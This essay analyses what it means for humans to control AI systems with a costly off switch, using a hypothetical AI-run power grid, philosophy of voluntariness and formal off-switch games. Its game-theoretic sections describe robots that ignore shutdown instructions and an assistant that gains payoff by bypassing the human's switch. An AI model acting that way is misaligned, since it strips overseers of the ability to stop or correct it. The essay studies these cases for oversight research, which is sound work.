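The office staff can choose the temperature and can also turn the heating off. Someone using the wolf classifier can close the program at any time, but cannot get it to recognise a husky in the snow. Its developers could retrain it, so for them it belongs in a different cell. On Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and gave the crew unreliable readings, and the crew then lost control of the aircraft completely. By then they could neither direct the aircraft nor stop it, since an airliner cannot halt in mid-air.

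The glider is the case most open to dispute. Its pilot cannot stop it in the air but can reliably land it on a chosen airfield within reach. Landing is a way of stopping, but the pilot can stop safely only by directing the glider well. A lorry whose brakes have failed is a less clear example, because the driver can still steer but has lost much of the power to arrive safely.

So neither power implies the other. The glider also counts against any definition that requires an off switch in every case, as Aguirre's does if we apply it beyond AI. A glider pilot can't stop over a forest, but we still think the pilot controls the glider. An off switch is necessary when we may need to stop the machine, and it seems reasonable to assume that we may need to stop AI systems.

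### What official definitions count as losing control

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Whether this matches the broad view depends on how we read "or". If people lose control only when they can no longer do any of the three, the grid's overseer still has control because they can shut the system down, much as the narrow view holds. If losing any one of the three is enough, the overseer lost control when they became unable to direct the system. The definition doesn't include cost, though "reliably" gives some support to doubts that a switch nobody dares to use should count.

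Chin and colleagues also discuss the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They list it with definitions that refer to AI systems operating outside human control. That wording doesn't define "control", so we can't use it alone to decide whether the grid is outside human control.

Adding a clause about recovery to a definition of loss of control wouldn't settle whether the grid qualifies, unless the definition also defines control. Suppose the clause counts control as lost when people could regain it only at enormous cost. On the broad view, the overseer lacks control now and would have to endure a blackout and train new dispatchers to get it back, so the grid qualifies. On the narrow view, the overseer never lost control, so the clause doesn't apply.

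Another approach, which Chin and colleagues attribute to Charlotte Stix and others, describes loss of control by its severity and persistence. This has the advantage of making recovery a matter of degree. A region that could train new dispatchers in a week would be better off than one that needed five years, even if the first day of the blackout were the same in both.

### Has anyone ever controlled an economy?

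The obvious objection to the broad view is that hardly anything would count as control. Finance ministers don't reliably get the growth they want, and governments are often surprised by the effects of their own laws. If control requires reliable direction, perhaps nobody has ever controlled an economy or a state, and it would be unfair to ask more of people who run machines. Some theorists accept that nobody controls an economy or a state. Watson and Brezovec (2025), quoted by Chin and colleagues, write that political systems "defy managerial control", and think outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it.

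Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative, observing how a system works and then shaping its conditions, looks a lot like indirect control. A delivery company sets routes, rules and bonuses rather than steering its lorries, and the parcels mostly arrive. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. If we didn't call any of this control, we would have no word for the difference between a government that can bring inflation down and one that can't.

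They add that control has levels, and losing control of a part may or may not mean losing control of the whole. The crew of the Titanic could have lost four watertight compartments and stayed afloat, but the iceberg opened five. The same event can also leave one person in control and another not. The head of the grid company can fail to direct the order of power cuts and still run the company's finances.

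This reply rescues the broad view from absurdity, but if control comes in degrees, we can no longer say that the overseer of the grid has none. Being able to stop the AI system gives the overseer some control, so the disagreement with the narrow view becomes one about how much is enough. Chin and colleagues do not set a general standard. They leave what counts as "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, which lets people gain control by wanting less. If people in a region gave up on protecting its hospitals and asked only for power on most days, they might count as fully in control. Chin and colleagues' best defence is that goals form a hierarchy, so dropping a small goal can be sensible if it protects a larger one. But keeping patients alive is already one of the larger goals. The broad view needs some account of which outcomes people are entitled to insist on, and a definition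 of control is unlikely to provide it.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy raises a more sweeping objection in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He claims that "no definition of control is both safe and desirable", because each leads to disaster or requires us to become something no longer human. He is writing about superintelligence. Even if he is right about that, people have long run power grids with neither result, so his claim gives us no reason to stop asking who directs the grid.

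The philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether we should want control so much. As Chin and colleagues summarise his 2022 paper, control can be direct or indirect and robust or fragile, and it isn't always good. Self-control is usually good, but control over others can be a terrible wrong, as slavery was. Some forms of control over AI systems might therefore be bad too. Vacek (2023) replied that limited but considerable control over AI systems is still desirable.

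Nyholm's objection is about the value of control, not its definition. We can't say what is wrong with slavery without recognising that slaveholders had a great deal of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. The objection would matter for a machine with interests of its own, but few people think that a program for dispatching electricity has any. If it did, the objection would apply at least as strongly to the narrow view, because the power to end the machine's existence at any moment would be more alarming than the power to tell it which customers to supply first.

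## Does a high price take away an ability or only make it expensive?

The overseer of the grid has two responses, on and off, if a disastrous act still counts as something a person can do, and only one if it doesn't. Philosophers have argued about this since antiquity, often using the example of a crew who throw their cargo overboard to save their ship from sinking in a storm.

### Cargo in a storm

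Aristotle discusses the example in *The Will*, Book III of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks when people deserve praise or blame. He calls an act compulsory if its cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing to it, as when a whirlwind carries someone away. Nobody would throw away property for its own sake, so the sailors' act is involuntary in the abstract. But they choose it at the time, in order to survive, and they move their own limbs. Aristotle concludes that such acts are "of a mixed nature" but closer to voluntary ones.

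In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external obstacles to motion. He wrote that a man who throws his goods into the sea because he fears sinking does it "very willingly, and may refuse to do it if he will". Hobbes also distinguished liberty from power. A man in chains lacks the liberty to move, but a man too ill to leave his bed lacks the power. On this account, an overseer whom guards keep out of the control room lacks the liberty to switch off the AI system, and one whose switch has broken lacks the power. An overseer who fears that switching it off would cause a blackout still has both the liberty and the power to do so.

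This supports the narrow view better than Frankfurt's driver does, but Hobbes supports that view only in part. Later in the chapter he describes laws as artificial chains, weak in themselves, that hold people "by the danger, though not by the difficulty of breaking them". In relation to these chains, a subject's liberty covers only what the laws leave open. A thief therefore has the bodily liberty to steal but not a subject's liberty to steal. The overseer's fear of a blackout works like one of these chains, since the overseer leaves the AI system running because of the danger of stopping it.

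The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar distinction between difficulty and cost. He wrote that carrying someone to Heathrow on the back of his bicycle would be extremely difficult for him but not costly, since he loved that kind of challenge and had nothing else to do that day. Writing a cheque for £500 would be costly but not difficult. An act that is difficult enough is impossible, while one that is costly enough is unbearable. Cohen imagined a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, and who often decides not to move them. The overseer is in much the same position, because throwing the switch takes a second and the suffering comes later.

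The bad consequences of an act can sometimes make it difficult to do, though. Cohen noted that a less robust man might find it hard to move his arms because he could not face what would follow, and Aristotle thought we should pardon some people who give way to pressure "too strong for human nature". An overseer who freezes at the thought of a blackout may be unable to act, at least for a while. Shutdown can also become difficult when it depends on other people. A minister may order it, but the engineers may refuse because their relatives are in the hospitals that would lose power. The system then keeps running against the minister's wishes, much as it would if the switch had broken.

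### No acceptable alternative

A rival tradition, which includes Cohen's work on Marx, holds that people are forced to do something when they have no acceptable alternative. On this view, a worker can be forced to take a job that no law requires him to take, and people can be forced to do one thing while still able to do another.

Serena Olsaretti turned this idea into a test of whether a choice is voluntary. Her book *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, as quoted by Bornschein, defines a choice as non-voluntary if and only if someone makes it because they believe their alternatives are unacceptable. She suggests judging acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, so a guest who considers every drink but champagne unacceptable cannot claim they had no choice but to drink it.

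Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review of her book, observes that in her scheme a person can be forced without anyone forcing them. She treats a man who hands his money to a gunman like a worker who accepts any wage to escape severe hardship, because neither has an acceptable alternative. That breadth may be a weakness in a theory of coercion, but it suits the grid. The company stopped hiring dispatchers, but nobody has threatened the overseer, and the AI system makes no demands of them.

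Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, retells two of Olsaretti's examples. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die on the journey, which makes her staying non-voluntary. Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a fence she cannot cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence isn't her reason for staying.

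An overseer who keeps a misbehaving system running for fear of a blackout is in Daisy's position. Wendy's position is that of an overseer who is happy with the system but has a broken switch. So Hobbes and Olsaretti needn't disagree about the grid. He would say the first overseer can switch the system off, and she could agree while denying that this overseer leaves it on voluntarily.

### Three claims about the overseer

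People who say that humans are in control because they have an off switch may mean any of three things:

- The overseer can switch the machine off.
- Leaving it on is a free choice.
- The overseer controls what it does.

However costly it is to switch the machine off, the overseer can almost always still do it. The exceptions are cases where the cost makes the overseer unable to, for example because the overseer freezes or the engineers refuse.

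Whether leaving the system on is a free choice depends on what "free" means. If it means that nobody prevents the overseer from choosing otherwise, the claim is also true. If it means "voluntary" in Olsaretti's sense, the answer depends on the overseer's reasons. On an ordinary day, the overseer leaves the system on because it works well, and this is voluntary even though the alternative is a blackout. When the system starts cutting off hospitals and the overseer leaves it on only to avoid a blackout, the choice becomes non-voluntary, even though C is still 80.

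Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the person believes. In one of Colburn's examples, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but her choice is still non-voluntary. Similarly, an overseer may leave the system on because they think nobody else can balance the grid, even though several retired dispatchers live nearby and are willing to come back. Telling the overseer about them would make a voluntary choice possible without changing the machine.

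Olsaretti's test is therefore a poor measure of control over a machine, because it depends so heavily on the overseer's state of mind. It is meant to help decide who should bear the consequences of a choice. The managers who stopped hiring presumably had an acceptable alternative, unlike the overseer in the crisis.

Being able to switch a machine off is also different from controlling what it does. An overseer who can make the AI system put hospitals first has a good deal of control over what it does, even if a shutdown would be terrible. If the overseer has only a switch, they have little control over the system's behavior beyond the conditions they can attach to letting it run, and even that control is weaker when a shutdown would do great harm.

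In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. He measures this dependence by exit costs, or what people would lose by leaving. The supplier might dominate the region in this sense. If the region can leave the supplier only by accepting a blackout, and the supplier can raise its prices whenever it likes, the region is in the supplier's power even if the grid's software works perfectly. The theory is about power among people and groups, so it doesn't imply that the software itself dominates anyone.

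### What we measure the loss against

Everything said so far about high costs depends on C excluding forgone benefits. Suppose the company keeps a full shift of dispatchers while its AI system improves. A day of electricity is now worth 300 to the region with the system running and 100 when the dispatchers do the work, so switching the system off lowers the day's value by 200. When the staff had gone and a day with the system running was worth 110, switching it off lowered the value by only 90. If the whole fall counted against control, the region that kept its dispatchers would have less control than the region that lost them. It would also lose more control each time engineers improved the software.

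This is absurd, because the region with dispatchers can go back to a service it managed with for years. Aristotle considered a similar argument, that pleasant and noble things compel us because they attract us from outside. He replied that every act would then be compulsory, since everyone acts for the sake of such things. Colburn likewise says that an option doesn't become unacceptable just because it would be irrational to choose it over a much better one. An overseer with a trained shift would be foolish to switch off a well-behaved system worth 300, but can do so without disaster.

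Exit costs need the same restriction. If they included everything people would miss, someone who loved their job and could easily find another decent one might count as more dependent on their employer than someone who hated their job and would go hungry without it.

Now suppose the system stays at 110 while the dispatchers retire one by one. The software, the switch and the residents' electricity supply don't change, but C rises from almost nothing to 80. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent human disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The region may have all of these while the dispatchers remain. Once they have gone, the overseer still has the right to decide but has nothing to replace the system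 with. An inspector looking for this change would learn more from the company's staff list than from the software.

The baseline can change over time. If the electricity worth 300 draws families and hospitals to the region for twenty years, a service worth 100 may no longer keep everyone warm. The dispatchers would be as skilled as ever, but they would no longer be a working alternative because they couldn't meet the region's essential needs. Part of what was once a forgone benefit would have become a shutdown cost, even though the company had dismissed nobody. A fallback therefore has to grow with people's needs.

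Some machines have never had an alternative. For example, a patient's heart might stop without a pacemaker. Nobody gave up another way of keeping the patient alive, so there is no obvious baseline for calculating C. On Olsaretti's test, switching the pacemaker off is plainly unacceptable, because she asks how badly off people would be, regardless of how they came to depend on it. The patient's death probably isn't part of C, though it is an overwhelming reason to leave the pacemaker on. Even if switching it off is unacceptable, the pacemaker isn't necessarily out of control, since doctors can adjust how it works without stopping it.

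### Who pays

C is the sum of losses that fall on different people. In a blackout, residents lose light and heat, while the head of the grid company might lose a bonus or a job. The overseers' own potential losses are a good guide to whether they will use the switch, but whether they should use it depends partly on what other people could lose.

Whoever controls the switch may lose much more or much less than other people do when it is used. A software company that suspends a hospital's account over an unpaid bill loses almost nothing, while the hospital loses access to its records, so we should expect the company to use its switch too readily. A trading firm whose AI system is destabilizing a market might lose most of its income by stopping the system, even though the public would be better off, so we should expect the firm to wait too long. We could not identify either problem from the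 total value of C alone.

Losses to others can still influence the overseer. In one of Aristotle's examples, a tyrant holds a man's parents or children and orders him to do something disgraceful. The man may obey even though he is in no danger. An overseer who cares about the hospital patients, or expects to stand trial if they die, will also take their losses into account.

Philosophers disagree about whether harm to others can make a choice non-voluntary. Colburn thinks only serious harm to the chooser can, although he includes harm to people whose well-being the chooser treats as their own. If harm to anyone else counted, he argues, many choices made from duty would be non-voluntary. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond may find it unacceptable to walk on, but still jumps in voluntarily and deserves praise.

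This implies that an overseer who leaves the system on solely to spare strangers a blackout does so voluntarily, while one who leaves it on solely to avoid personal ruin does not. Oddly, the selfish overseer then has an excuse that the conscientious one lacks. Colburn can reply that people may be excused on other grounds, and that the conscientious overseer may deserve praise instead. Olsaretti's reply to his article, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepts that beliefs matter but argues that the moral character of the options should count too. On her view, the conscientious overseer's choice may also be non-voluntary. The dispute affects whom we should hold responsible afterwards, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether either overseer will use the switch.

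Maritime law addresses this problem for sailors through the rule of general average. When a crew throws cargo overboard to save the ship and the remaining cargo, the owners of the ship and of the surviving cargo share the loss. A captain therefore has less reason to hesitate for fear of ruining one merchant.

### How high is too high?

Even if a costly switch leaves the overseer able to stop the machine, the cost may at some point be so high that the switch no longer gives any control worth having. Aristotle doubted that anyone could lay down rules for choosing between two evils, because particular cases differ so much. Three rules are still worth comparing.

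The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. We might say the switch stops giving control once C exceeds 50 a day, or once using it would kill anyone. Colburn's threshold for voluntariness is a loss so serious that it would be unreasonable to expect someone to bear it. Regulators could apply a fixed threshold without predicting what the machine will do.

The main weakness of a fixed threshold is that it ignores the harm that switching off would prevent. With a threshold of 50, the overseer of the grid lost control when the dispatchers left and C, the cost of switching off, reached 80. But if the AI system were about to destroy transformers worth 10,000, the overseer would have every reason to switch it off at once, and the switch would serve its purpose, just as a captain who won't throw a valuable cargo overboard in a light swell may readily do so when the ship is sinking.

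Another possibility is that control comes in degrees and shrinks steadily as C rises. Lovett treats domination this way by using the phrase "to the extent". This avoids the strange idea that a cost of 49 leaves control intact and a cost of 51 destroys it. However, it doesn't tell a regulator whether to license the grid's AI system. If the regulator decides that a certain degree of control is enough, they are using a fixed threshold again. And as long as control never falls to zero, the grid company can truthfully say that people still have some, however bad a blackout would be.

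A third rule compares C with the harm that switching off would prevent. If C is 80, the switch gives useful control over a fault that costs the region 500 a day, but not over one that costs 30. (An overseer deciding whether to stop the system would also count the lost benefit of 10 and consider how likely the harm is.) This rule explains why the captain's willingness depends on the weather.

The best objection to this rule is that it makes control depend on how badly the machine behaves. Suppose the machine wastes 30 on Monday and starts doing 500 of damage a day on Tuesday. The rule implies that the overseer lacked control on Monday and gained it on Tuesday, although the switch and the staff were the same on both days. It seems perverse to say that people gain control of a machine because it has become more dangerous.

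We can avoid this by asking which harms the switch protects people against, instead of whether the overseer has control on a given day. On both Monday and Tuesday, the grid's switch is useful protection against harms well above 80 a day, but not against smaller ones. The supplier could overcharge the region by 30 a day for years without giving the overseer a good enough reason to cause a blackout.

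## How much is an off switch worth when using it is costly?

A switch that protects people only against severe harms is worth less than one that also protects them against minor harms. We can estimate the difference with a simple game that computer scientists originally designed to find out when a machine has reason to let people switch it off.

### A robot that asks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, described a human and a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The human knows U. The robot doesn't, and has only a belief about how likely each value is. It moves first and has three options:

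- Act at once and bypass the human, who gets U.
- Switch itself off, so that the human gets 0.
- Announce what it would like to do and wait. The human then lets it act and gets U, or switches it off and gets 0.

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 40 or −20 (these figures are invented). Acting at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational human will allow the action when it is worth 40 and stop it when it is worth −20, for an average of 20. So the robot does best by waiting.

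Waiting helps the robot because the human's choice gives it information it lacks. If the human stops the robot, the action must have been bad, and the robot serves its own goal better by not taking it. Lightning that disabled the robot at random would give it no such information, so the robot would have good reason to guard against lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

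The robot has less to gain by waiting when it is more certain about U, or when it expects the action to be very good. It may also do better to act at once if the human often chooses badly. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The robot's model of what people want can also be wrong. In a game from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programming error makes the robot ignore an instruction to shut down in 5% of cases. The loss is 50 each time, so the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the maximum gain of 2 in that game.

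The proof also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

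| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So even a perfectly rational person may get the best results from an assistant that sometimes bypasses the off switch.

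Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything the assistant knows. If the person knows only some of it, learning more can reduce how often the assistant should defer, as happens in one variant. They warn that a higher payoff isn't always desirable, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. It might, for example, leave out their wish to be asked.

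### What the cost does to the switch's value

In the original game, switching off has a payoff of 0 "without loss of generality", so every other payoff is measured relative to where the shutdown leaves people. This is harmless for studying the robot's incentives, but it leaves out the cost of the shutdown. We therefore set 0 as the baseline in which people had kept a working alternative to the machine, and give switching off a payoff of −C, where C is the shutdown cost.

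Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not make this change, and the resulting formulas and figures do not come from any of these papers. Three other models are partial precedents. The model that Garber and colleagues use allows shutdown to have any payoff, though the payoff is 0 in the file example. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) contains a game in which people who shut down a cooperative AI lose its benefits and also bear "costs of shutdown". *The Oversight Game* (2025) puts a cost on consulting the human but keeps the payoff of shutdown at 0.

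An informed overseer will now switch the machine off only if U is below −C. Suppose C is 30 for the robot whose action is worth 40 or −20. The overseer will accept −20, because stopping the robot would give −30. The switch works, but the overseer will never use it, so the average payoff is 10, the same as without a switch.

Most machines have more than two possible outcomes. If U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the switch adds this much to the average payoff:

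value of the switch = σφ(d) − (μ + C)Φ(−d), where d = (μ + C)/σ

Here φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and Φ(−d) is the share of the curve more than d standard deviations below the mean. That share is also how often the overseer uses the switch.

On an average day, the grid's AI system is worth 10 more than the old staff were, so μ is 10. Let σ be 20. If trained staff can take over at once, C is 0 and d is 0.5. The overseer then uses the switch on 30.9% of days, and the switch is worth 20 × 0.352 − 10 × 0.309, or 3.96 a day. If the staff have left but a few retired dispatchers could keep the service at 70 instead of 100, C is 30. The overseer then uses the switch on only 2.3% of days, and its worth falls to 0.17 a day. The table adds a milder case and the full blackout from the original example.

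| Shutdown cost (C) | How often the overseer uses the switch | What the switch is worth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 15.9% | 1.67 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.0003% | 0.00001 |

As an off switch becomes more costly to use, its value falls faster than how often it is used. At a cost of 30, the overseer uses the switch about a fourteenth as often as when using it costs nothing, but the switch is worth less than a twentieth as much, because each use also saves less once we subtract the cost.

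A very good machine can have the same figures. If a system is worth 40 more than a trained staff who are still there to take over, its free switch is also worth 0.17 a day, because the formula depends only on the sum of μ and C. That switch is worth little because people seldom need it. The system does worse than the staff would on 2.3% of days, and the overseer stops it on all of them. In the region that lost its staff, the system does worse than they would have on 30.9% of days, but the overseer lets it run on nearly all of those because stopping it is too costly. The region is 3.79 a day worse off than it would be with a free switch, so a fallback that brought C down to 0 would be worth that much.

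Because the robot in the game shares the human's payoff, the value of the switch is also what the robot gains by waiting instead of acting at once. A high shutdown cost therefore weakens both the human's reason to use the switch and the robot's reason to leave it alone. Waiting can lower the robot's expected payoff only if the human is fallible. Suppose the overseer mistakenly shuts the system down on 1% of the days when it should keep running. If C is 0, these mistakes reduce the payoff by an average of 0.14 a day, which is small compared with the switch's value of 3.96. If C is 30, they reduce it by 0.40, which is more than the switch's value of 0.17, so the region would be better off without a switch.

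It would be reckless to remove a real switch because of this calculation. A bell curve makes disasters extremely rare. With these figures, a day worse than −90 would come about once in 3.5 million days, and real failures may be much more common. If we double σ to 40, a switch that costs 30 to use is worth 3.33 a day, nearly as much as the free switch was worth before. When C is high, almost all of the switch's value comes from rare, very bad outcomes, which are also the hardest to estimate.

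### How sure the overseer has to be

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows U. In practice, the overseer is more likely to have a suspicion, prompted by, say, an odd pattern of power cuts that could be a fault or a coincidence.

Suppose a sound system gains B for the region and a faulty one loses L, and let p be the probability of a fault. Leaving the system on is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and switching it off is worth −C. The overseer should therefore switch it off when

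p > (B + C)/(B + L)

With B at 10 and L at 100, a free switch is worth using once the chance of a fault exceeds 9%. If C is 30, the chance has to exceed 36%. An overseer who thinks a fault is 25% likely would be right to stop the system if the switch is free and right to leave it running if C is 30, though the evidence is the same. If C is as large as L, no amount of evidence justifies a shutdown.

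If a fault would cost 10,000 instead of 100, the overseer should act at a 0.4% probability of a fault, even when C is 30. The cost of switching off therefore matters less as the stakes rise, because any serious suspicion of a disastrous fault will exceed 0.4%. This is the most reassuring result for people who rely on a costly switch, but it has two qualifications. First, a cost of 30 still makes the threshold four times what it would be with a free switch (0.1%), and hardly anyone can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.4%. Second, C may grow with L. A system that runs a country's grid could do more damage than one that runs a region's, but it would also be worse to lose. If C rose to 1,000, the threshold would be about 10%.

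Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, derives a threshold of the same form, but with the cost of overseeing the machine. Tong notes that a shutdown in the model lasts only one round and so has no cost of its own. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Grabbing it is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, which is below the threshold of 34%, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot's sensors have detected a broken bracket, but asking her has a cost and the robot expects her to agree anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the load falls.

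Tong's remedy is to make the request a credible warning. If the operator knows that the robot asks only when there is real danger, she can infer from a request that the shelf is damaged, and she will stop the robot, however safe she thought it was before. This is useful when the switch is costly, because the higher C is, the more confident the overseer must be of danger before acting, and a reliable warning can provide that confidence.

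The file example shows how much a warning can matter. Suppose refusing to run the code is worth −2 instead of 0. If the assistant always asks, a person on version 1.0 will agree, because running the code is worth −1 on average. The person never uses the switch, and half the time the computer crashes, which is worth −5. If the assistant asks only about the newer code, the person learns from the question that the code is dangerous and refuses, accepting −2 to avoid the crash.

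Without such a warning, the overseer has to learn from experience. A higher threshold makes this take longer, and the region bears the damage in the meantime. Suppose a fault seems 1% likely at first, and each odd power cut is twice as likely if there is a fault. After four odd cuts the probability is 14%, which is enough for an overseer to use a free switch. An overseer who faces a cost of 30 needs six, which raise the probability to 39%. Tong finds more generally that the expected wait is roughly the distance in log-odds between the first estimate and the threshold, divided by how much evidence each round provides.

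### Threats nobody would carry out

Much of the case for the narrow view rested on the idea that a switch can influence a machine's supplier without anyone using it. That works only if the threat to use the switch is credible, meaning it would be in the threatener's interest to carry it out if the supplier ignored it.

Suppose C is 30 and the supplier raises its price until the region is 20 worse off than it was with its old staff. The supplier can ignore the overseer's threat to switch the system off, because carrying it out would leave the region 30 below that baseline instead of 20. The supplier can take the whole benefit of 10 that the system brings, and almost 30 more, before the threat becomes credible. In general, a machine or its operator can impose losses of up to C unpunished.

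Several writers had proposed measuring person A's power over person B by the changes that A can cause in B's behaviour. In response, the economist John Harsanyi (1962) argued in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* that an adequate measure must also include what it costs A to acquire or use the power, and what it costs B not to comply.

If we look only at effects, the overseer is equally powerful whether C is 0 or 30, since the system stops either way. People usually talk about off switches this way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), for example, claims that our ability to control a robot "ultimately depends on our capacity to switch it off". By Harsanyi's argument, the overseer's power also depends on what using the switch would cost the region and the supplier. A shutdown might ruin a supplier with one customer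 but hardly affect one with fifty. Harsanyi developed a separate measure for cases where both sides can put pressure on each other, and the grid may be one of them, since the supplier can also threaten to withdraw.

One good reply for a defender of the narrow view is that the overseer can commit in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not abuse a decisive advantage gained through AI. It describes two devices that would also work for threats. Costly signals change what an action costs, and foreclosure guarantees take an option away. The grid company could sign a contract under which it forfeits 15 to an outside body if it leaves the system running after a loss of 20. Leaving it on would then cost 35 and switching it off 30, so the threat to switch it off would be credible. Or the company could install an automatic trip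 that stops the system once losses reach 20, whatever the overseer wants at the time.

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the ability to commit generally strengthens whoever has it, if they use it carefully. But it also makes extortion easier, and some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. The automatic trip convinces the supplier because it takes the decision away from the overseer, so the region gains bargaining power by giving up some human control over the switch. A broken sensor could also needlessly cause a shutdown costing 30. If the company lets someone override the trip, the supplier can expect them to do so.

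Repeated dealings can also make a threat credible. If the supplier overcharges by 5 a month, one month's overcharge doesn't justify a shutdown that costs 30. But if a short shutdown would end the overcharging for good, it would pay for itself in a little over six months, even counting the benefit lost during the shutdown. A patient overseer may therefore be willing to carry out the threat, and a supplier who expects that may never overcharge. But game theorists have long known that repetition makes a wide range of outcomes stable, including some in which the supplier exploits the region year after year and the region never thinks it worth resisting. Repetition also doesn't help against a single disaster, because there are no later dealings for a shutdown to improve.

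The strongest reply may be that a shutdown also hurts the supplier. Suppose the supplier gains 5 by skipping a safety check but would lose 200 if the region switched its system off. Skipping the check is then a bad bet if the chance of a shutdown is more than one in forty. The supplier can't rule out a shutdown that would be bad for the region, because the overseer might act out of anger or under pressure from voters. The overseer also may not bear most of C, the cost of the shutdown. A minister who would win an election by standing up to the supplier can make a credible threat even if the blackout would be terrible for everyone else.

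### Ten small harms

A series of harms can be bad enough to justify a shutdown even if no single one is. Suppose the grid's AI system is going to cause ten harms of 5 each, and C is 30. An overseer who knew this at the outset should switch it off, since that would cost 30 and prevent harm worth 50. (For simplicity, this ignores the benefit of running the system.)

The overseer probably doesn't know in advance that ten harms are coming. The first looks like an isolated mistake, and nobody would black out a region over a loss of 5. Suppose the overseer recognises the pattern only after the fifth harm. The remaining five total 25, so a shutdown that costs 30 is no longer worthwhile. The overseer makes a sensible decision each time, and the region suffers the full 50. A shutdown comes out ahead only before the fourth harm, because after it the remaining six total 30, exactly the cost of shutting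 down.

This kind of drift happens only if the harms will eventually end. If they would go on forever, a shutdown would be worth its cost however late the overseer realised it. But an overseer who keeps expecting the next fix to work may act as if the harms are always about to end. The shutdown cost, C, can also rise while the overseer hesitates. If C starts at 0 and rises by 10 each time a dispatcher retires, then after the first retirement preventing a single harm of 5 no longer justifies a shutdown, and after the third even preventing five such harms doesn't.

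It might help to set a limit on total harm in advance, for example by switching the system off once it has done 15 of damage. Seven harms totalling 35 would still remain, so a shutdown would be worthwhile. This rule counts past losses because they are useful evidence of what is coming, even though economists usually advise people to ignore losses that no decision can recover. It makes the overseer act while there is still enough harm left to prevent. But it will sometimes cause a needless shutdown. If the harms were going to stop after the third, the region would lose 30 by switching the system off and prevent nothing.

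### The price of steering by replacement

An overseer who can replace one system after another has more variety, in Ashby's terms, than one who can only switch a system off. We can roughly estimate the cost of these replacements.

Suppose one candidate system in ten would put hospitals before factories, and nobody can tell whether a system will do so until it is running. Each replacement has a cost of 30, because there is no system in place while engineers connect the next one. If the current system is a random pick, the overseer will need nine replacements on average to find a suitable one, at a total cost of 270. There is also about an 11% chance of needing more than twenty replacements, at a cost of over 600.

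Once the present system has proved unsuitable, the overseer can expect to make ten more replacements, at a total cost of 300. So it makes sense to start only if a suitable system would be worth at least 300 more than the present one over its lifetime. The same is true after every failure, because the overseer learns nothing about the next candidate from a failed one. After spending 270 on nine failed replacements, the overseer still expects to spend another 300. These figures leave out any harm that the unsuitable systems do before the overseer replaces them.

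If C were 0, the overseer could keep trying candidates until they got the grid they wanted. The overseer could also reduce the total cost by learning more about the candidates before installing them. If simulator tests could rule out half of the unsuitable ones, the expected number of replacements would fall from nine to four and a half, and the expected cost from 270 to 135.

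## Where do the costs of switching off come from, and what has happened when AI systems were withdrawn?

The examples so far have given C a value, such as 80 a day for a grid company with no dispatchers. Real shutdown costs build up over years, usually without anyone intending it. Other services come to rely on a system, people lose the skills to do its work, and its owner comes to need the income. Rivals may get ahead while it is off, and some users may be too attached to it to accept a replacement.

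Two withdrawals provide some evidence about whether such costs stop people from switching systems off. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and soon brought it back. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models for everyone because of a US government order.

### Services that rely on the system

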